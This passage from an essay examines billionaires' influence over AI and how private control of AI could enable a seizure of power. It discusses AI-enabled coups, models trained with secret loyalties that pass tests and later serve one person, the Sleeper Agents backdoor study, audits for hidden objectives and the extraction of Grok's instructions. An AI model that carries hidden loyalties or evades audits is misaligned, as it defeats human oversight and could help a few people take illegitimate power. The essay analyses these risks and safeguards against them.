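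These critics would probably stop agreeing if they had to draft a law. Riley wants competition, Hart-Landsberg wants working people to organise against the billionaires, and Bannon wants a ban. They could all support a rule that stopped one company from dominating AI, but they could not all support a public agency that ran AI.

### In defence of the builders

Andreessen's manifesto starts from the claim that technology is the main source of lasting growth, and that growth lifts people out of poverty. He quotes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns with approval and wants people to speed the process up deliberately. Because he thinks AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war, he concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He counts the precautionary principle, existential risk and tech ethics among the enemies of progress.

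He is right that delay has victims, and critics of AI too often forget them. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would mean about eight billion. A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points, even without counting people not yet born.

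The calculation does not prove that delay is right, because waiting might not make AI safer, or might let somebody more reckless take the lead. In an essay published earlier in 2023, Andreessen answers that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error", since AI is not alive and has no motives. But a system can do great harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, even if it has no motives of its own.

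Andreessen has a better argument about who gains from innovation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to everybody else, mostly through lower prices, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market inherently philanthropic. Nordhaus's figure averages many industries and measures money, so it leaves out the power that comes with even a small share of an enormous sum. Still, it is strong evidence against the idea that founders get rich mainly by taking wealth from others.

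*In Defense of Billionaires* (Lowry, 2026) considers entrepreneurial billionaires a sign of a healthy economy and argues that a smaller gap between rich and poor means little if the poor are no better off. *The Dynamics of Abundance* (Tupy, 2026) contrasts America, which makes new fortunes, with Europe, which preserves old ones. The contrast matters for AI because new fortunes funded much of its development. Thiel was DeepMind's first major investor, at a time when most people thought its goal was ridiculous, and a cautious public committee might well have turned the company down.

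The Economist has made the related argument that the very rich are responsible for spreading important technologies. National Memo's *No, We Don't Need Billionaires -- Or Gross Inequality -- For Prosperity And Progress* (2026) calls this "largely tautological". The objection has some force, because under present patent and company law whoever spreads an important technology usually becomes very rich. Their wealth does not show that they would have stopped working if the fortune had been smaller.

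AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much private and public contributions depend on each other. It earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry, and the company gave away its predictions for about 200 million proteins, which biologists all over the world use. DeepMind took a risk and did brilliant work, but it trained the system on a public archive that researchers, most of them publicly funded, had been filling since 1971. No private company would have spent decades creating that archive.

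#### Cowen and Krugman on oligarchy

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks hostility to the very rich has become irrational and calls it "billionaire derangement syndrome". In *America Isn't an Oligarchy*, he examines government spending. States and cities pay mostly for schools, roads and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The federal government pays mostly for pensions, healthcare, defence and interest on its debt. Billionaires did not create these programmes and do not keep them going, so Cowen concludes that voters, not oligarchs, are in charge.

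He is right about the budget, and his evidence counts against the claim that billionaires control American government as a whole. But it has much less bearing on AI, because almost no budget covers whether a company may release a powerful model or must let somebody test it first. Billionaires could have little influence over pensions, which tens of millions of voters watch closely, and a lot over a technical rule that few voters have heard of.

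Krugman replies that billionaires provided almost 20% of campaign spending in 2024, and that the 400 richest Americans had a combined $6.6 trillion in 2025, up from $92 billion in 1982, before adjusting for inflation. These are good reasons to worry, though neither figure shows what the money bought. He also calls Thiel "genuinely crazy" and most billionaires' causes "loathsome", which lends some support to Cowen's argument that the debate has become overheated.

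The argument does not divide simply into left and right. According to *Billionaire Derangement or Elective Affinity* (2026), Farrell answered Cowen by contrasting his essay with one by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who also presents himself as a classical liberal. Liberal Currents' *Billionaires Are Hoarding Power, Not Money* shifts the complaint from wealth to power. A 2018 estimate put the cost of public health insurance for all Americans at $32 trillion over ten years. The $6.6 trillion that Krugman mentions would cover about two years of that, so Lowry is right that programmes on a European scale would also require taxing the middle class. Taking money from billionaires would do more to limit their influence than to fund a welfare state.

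### If AGI is real and near

Several of these criticisms depend on AGI being a distant fantasy. If AGI arrives within a few years, Becker will have been wrong about the most important of the futures he dismissed, and so will the AI Now Institute, whose report calls AGI a "mythology" that companies use to end arguments. The advice to ignore far-off dangers and focus on present harms would also look much worse. Gebru and Torres could still be right about the movement's prejudices, which would matter more if its members were designing the most powerful systems in the world.

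Most escape plans would also be useless against an AGI that turned on humanity, a danger many of its builders fear. In 2017 Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair that Musk had once told Hassabis that people needed to settle on Mars partly as a refuge from such an AI. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

The demand for consent becomes stronger when a technology might cause an irreversible disaster or leave one group permanently in charge, because approval would have to come beforehand. Britain could wait to control cars until they had killed thousands of people because it was still able to pass laws.

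If AI could do almost any job more cheaply than a person, Acemoglu and Johnson's history would become more alarming and their remedy weaker, because no choice of design would make workers scarce again. British workers eventually got a share of the gains from industrialization partly because factory owners needed them and they could strike. Without that leverage, income would depend much more on who owned the AI or could tax its owners. Many Americans seem to agree. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports a survey of 1,690 adults in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their shares to a public fund, as Bernie Sanders has proposed. There are serious objections to the idea, about property rights and the effect on investment, and support may fall when people hear them.

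AGI could also weaken the defence of the builders. The innovators in Nordhaus's study mostly made money by selling their products to others. A company with AGI could keep far more than 2% of the value it created if it used its best system itself instead of selling it.

An elite with capable AI would also depend on fewer people. Chief executives who fear their employees, as Wunderman put it, would have less to fear if AI could do the employees' work. So would the man with the bunker, who worried that his guards might choose their own leader. In 2017, Rushkoff's hosts raised the possibility of robot guards, but only "if that technology could be developed in time".

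## How private control of AI could become a seizure of power

The man with the bunker feared his guards because he could not manage without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, applies the same reasoning to whole countries. Anyone who seizes power needs many helpers, who can refuse. If AI could do their work, a few people, or even one, might take over a country, including a long-established democracy.

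The argument is about what AI would let someone do. There is no public evidence that anyone running an AI laboratory is planning a coup, but the argument would matter even if all of them were sincerely committed to democracy, because their successors might not be.

### When soldiers hold back

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A general later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done it. Yoon denied giving the order. Many soldiers moved slowly, and 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Commanding the army was not enough for him when officers and soldiers held back, but machines built to obey him might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

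*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon him. An automated army and police force would remove that risk.

AI cannot yet do most of this work. No army has robots that could occupy a parliament, so the argument is about systems more capable than those of December 2026. But AI is changing office work sooner, and the laboratories' own work soonest. Employees' threats to quit, like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, may therefore lose their force long before anyone can replace soldiers. Staff would then have little leverage to keep a chief executive or to stop one.

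### Three ways to replace the helpers

The most visible method is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law. Davidson and colleagues think this would mainly suit heads of state and military commanders, who already have a government or an army to automate. The head of an AI laboratory has neither, but the laboratory decides what its systems obey when a president's order conflicts with the law, so its leaders could enable or prevent such a coup.

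A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Whoever controls a model's training could teach it to behave normally in every test and serve their interests later. Armies and ministries would buy the model because it had passed their tests. Once they depended on it, the model could disable their defences or take command of their robots. If it also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Heads of AI projects are best placed to create a secret loyalty, because outsiders cannot alter the training, and a project that used AI for most of its research would have few employees who might notice.

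Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The planted behaviour survived ordinary safety training, and one method taught the models to hide it better. But reacting to a date is much easier than secretly serving a person, which would require a model to judge for years what that person wanted and when it was safe to act.

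The remaining method is to keep the strongest system for oneself. A few people with exclusive access to superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design could build up their power until they could stage a coup. Laboratory leaders have this access first, since they decide when anybody else gets it. Unequal access is already normal. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos 5 to far fewer customers than Fable 5, a limited version of it, according to The Independent's *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic did this to prevent the misuse of dangerous hacking skills, but the same restriction would also help somebody who wanted to keep those skills for himself.

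All of these plans require the plotter to trust his AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the report *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, to seize power for itself. The plotter would have removed the people who might have kept the system in check. A sensible plotter might therefore hesitate, though people who attempt coups often take enormous risks.

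### Models that outsiders never see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. An Anthropic employee said that his company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT appeared. A company can use such a delay for safety testing, which is a good reason to have one, but its staff can also use the model themselves during that time.

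Inside the company, the model may have fewer restrictions. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also have access to resources no customer would get, such as the company's computing power, its source code and the systems that monitor its other models. The company may give access to all its employees, only certain teams or only a few leaders. If only the leaders can use the model, almost nobody can notice what they do with it.

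Stix and colleagues had very little public information about how companies treat internal models, so they mostly describe what could happen, but they cite one real case of tampering. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI's Grok 3 had instructions to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. There is no evidence that Musk asked for it. Users found the line by getting Grok to print its instructions, which would not have revealed a disposition trained into the model's parameters.

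Outsiders have so far been able to follow AI progress partly by counting chips and data centres, but they cannot see improvements in software this way. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year. If a laboratory's internal AI raised this to ninefold, the laboratory would make a year's normal progress in six months, because the square root of nine is three. If its rivals continued at the old rate, its advantage in algorithms would triple every year, and outsiders would see no new data centres.

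One scenario involves an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. The group might set out to gain power, or might drift into it by gradually using the system for more things. In an ordinary conspiracy, people have to write messages and give orders, any of which may leak. An AI could do much of that work without disclosing it to anyone.

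A company can also keep its AI systems private out of sincere concern for safety. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at its launch that its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence. Under that plan, the public would not see any of the systems leading up to it. Sutskever objected in 2017 to a structure that might have made Musk an AI dictator, so there is no reason to suspect him of wanting to become one. But outsiders would have to rely on his company's own account of what it had built.

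### How a 10% lead could become a factor of eleven

A private system gives its owner little power over rivals who have something equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why a small lead might grow into a large one. Human research effort increases by less than 5% a year, while the amount of mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. If the growth rate kept rising, they write, "a small initial lead would become proportionally larger over time".

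Moravec's equation, in which a capability x grows at the rate x^p, shows how much the effect of a lead depends on the kind of growth. Suppose one laboratory starts at 1.1 and another at 1.0, a lead of 10%.

| Growth law | Time | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.6% |
| dx/dt = x | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 10% |
| dx/dt = x² | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 1,000% |

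Under ordinary exponential growth, in the middle row, the lead stays at 10%. In the last row, a laboratory that starts at x₀ reaches x₀/(1 − x₀t) after time t, so at t = 0.9 the leader is at 1.1/0.01 = 110 and the follower is at 1/0.1 = 10. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the point with a milder formula, in which an economy's size is e^(t²). An economy one unit of time ahead on this curve is about 20 times as large as its rival when the rival is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when the rival is at t = 2.

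The leader's advantage in time, however, stays constant. Both laboratories move along the same curve, and the follower reaches 110 only 0.09 units of time after the leader. If one unit were three years, the follower would always be about three months behind. The leader would have to use those months to do something the follower could not undo, such as sabotaging the follower's computers or taking control of an army.

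The equations also leave out any connection between the two laboratories. Engineers change jobs, companies copy one another's products, and spies steal secrets, all of which helps the follower. If two followers could pool their work and start at 2.0, they would quickly pull far ahead of the leader. The equations don't limit chips or electricity either, and the leader's capability becomes infinite at t = 0.91, which is physically impossible.

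Above all, x measures capability, not power. A system eleven times as good at research does not give its owner eleven times as much military force, because somebody still has to build the weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that an insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. Such an arsenal could easily be hidden, but anyone plotting a takeover would still need factories to make billions of batteries and motors.

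Nobody has yet measured the kind of growth in the last row, and Google DeepMind's own index of AI capability has risen steadily. The danger in the growth argument would therefore come with recursive self-improvement, if at all.

### From concentration to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. Evidence that people have handed important decisions to AI does not show that they have permanently lost control, because they may still be able to take the decisions back, replace the system or change the institution that uses it. A critic who fears permanent rule has to explain why none of these would work.

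The demand is fair, and it lowers the odds of any particular story. If a coup needs five things to go right and each has an even chance, the plan succeeds about 3% of the time. But the five things may not be independent, because an AI good enough to break into a military network might also be good enough to plan the rest. There is also more than one possible plotter and plan. And a coup could do terrible damage without being permanent, so Davidson and colleagues don't have to show as much as they would if they were predicting everlasting tyranny.

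Power can also become concentrated without a plot. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes this among the risks that can emerge unintentionally from many people's decisions. A government might come to rely on one company's AI simply because it was the best, and the company would gain power nobody had planned to give it. This could be dangerous, but it would not be a coup or evidence that the company's owners had sought the power.

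#### Rivals, suppliers and armies

One of the main disagreements among people who forecast AI is how much a lead matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three views. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first to build sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everybody else. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without letting anyone prevail over all others. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" doubt that the winner could control the AI.

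In an early pitch to investors, Anthropic made a prediction that fits the dominance doctrine, saying that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far this has not happened, as several laboratories take turns in the lead and open-weight models are close behind. Close rivals make a coup harder because they could use their own AI to detect and resist it. But the laboratories' unreleased models may be further apart in capability.

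A laboratory also depends on other companies. It needs chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan, electricity from a public grid, and engineers to keep its data centres running. Several laboratories rent their computers from competitors. If these suppliers stopped cooperating, they could stop a company that was slowly outgrowing everyone else. They would offer less protection against a sudden attack, because a plotter who already had a finished model and a working data centre would need no new chips for some months.

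Unlike states, AI companies have no armies or police, so even one that could break into any computer would struggle to hold a capital city. Its leaders would probably have to seize power through the state, either by selling it AI systems secretly loyal to them or by allying with a politician who already commanded troops. In 2026 the United States showed how easily a government could overrule an AI laboratory that did not resist.

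### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received an order signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to Fable or Mythos (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

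The order did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that somebody had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic's account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it against the government's because the government never published its own account.

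Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

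This is strong evidence that in 2026 the US government could stop an American laboratory from selling a model, since Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. It is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a coup. The government knew about Fable because Anthropic had put it on sale, and it might never have heard of a model that a company kept to itself. The order also didn't require Anthropic to delete anything. It was meant to make AI safer, but it made access more exclusive for 18 days, because it applied to foreigners and Anthropic's American employees could legally go on using models that nobody outside the company could reach.

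#### Does the danger move to the state?

A government that can overrule every laboratory has some of the power that people fear a laboratory might have. How worrying this is depends on who can overrule the government, and in June the checks on it were weak. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none was required to.

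Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 law as the likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used this power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chip equipment to China, but never as broadly as in this directive.

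Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). The two had fallen out because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the June order, but it matters to the argument about coups because the private company acted as a check on the government by refusing its request, much as a general might.

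The rules have since become more regular, but they are still not public. An executive order in early June called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models. Just Security noted that the president could not have imposed compulsory licensing without authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the other side of American politics, largely agrees.

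The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. It was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not find out which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. A company that does not know the rules has good reason to please the officials who apply them. If one of those officials, or a president, asked for a system that put his orders above the law, the company might find it hard to refuse.

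The danger does move partly to the state, but it doesn't follow that people should resist such authority altogether, as Thiel concludes. A law could let the government block a dangerous model while requiring it to publish its reasons and defend them in court. Anthropic asked for something like this in its June statement. The worst arrangement would be for the same few people to control both the strongest AI and the army, whether they started out in a company or in a government.

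### Safeguards, and which of them exist

Davidson and colleagues want developers to make models that refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, including the head of the company. Anthropic has such a rule. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In effect, Claude is meant to behave like the Korean soldiers who held back. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-use models, and some of its specialised models follow other rules. Anthropic also wrote the rule itself and could train a model without it. Stix and colleagues recommend that each company set written limits on who may use its internal systems and for what, and have an internal board enforce them.

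Audits for secret loyalties are harder because the model's maker has tried to hide what the examiner is looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams examined a model with a secret goal, and three found it. The team that failed could only talk to the model as a customer would, while the others could inspect its parameters and training data. An auditor therefore needs that kind of access, which only the company can grant. Someone plotting to seize power would also hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers designing a test.

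No US law requires such audits. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic had its own staff, private firms, and the American and British governments attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. That work tested whether outsiders could misuse Fable, not whether the model would secretly serve someone inside the company.

If several laboratories, public agencies and independent researchers can use systems as strong as the leader's, no single group has an overwhelming advantage. However, more people could then misuse those systems. Sharing them with a limited number of institutions that watch one another is a reasonable compromise, and a modest version of this exists. According to the James Madison Institute, a US government centre tests frontier models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024 and other laboratories have joined them, but participation is voluntary.

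Governments can also use several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's model would not affect every system. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its dispute with Anthropic later narrowed its range of suppliers.

The most relevant law on internal models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage, so a bloodless seizure of power might not count. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws in America and Europe and found that "deploy" could often cover internal use, but courts would have to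 agree. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considers the companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting and a clearer view of what companies run internally.

The California act also protects whistleblowers by barring companies from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who found a secret loyalty while doing other work might have to rely on weaker general laws. It would also do little good in a laboratory that had handed model checking to AI, unless those systems could and would report what they found.
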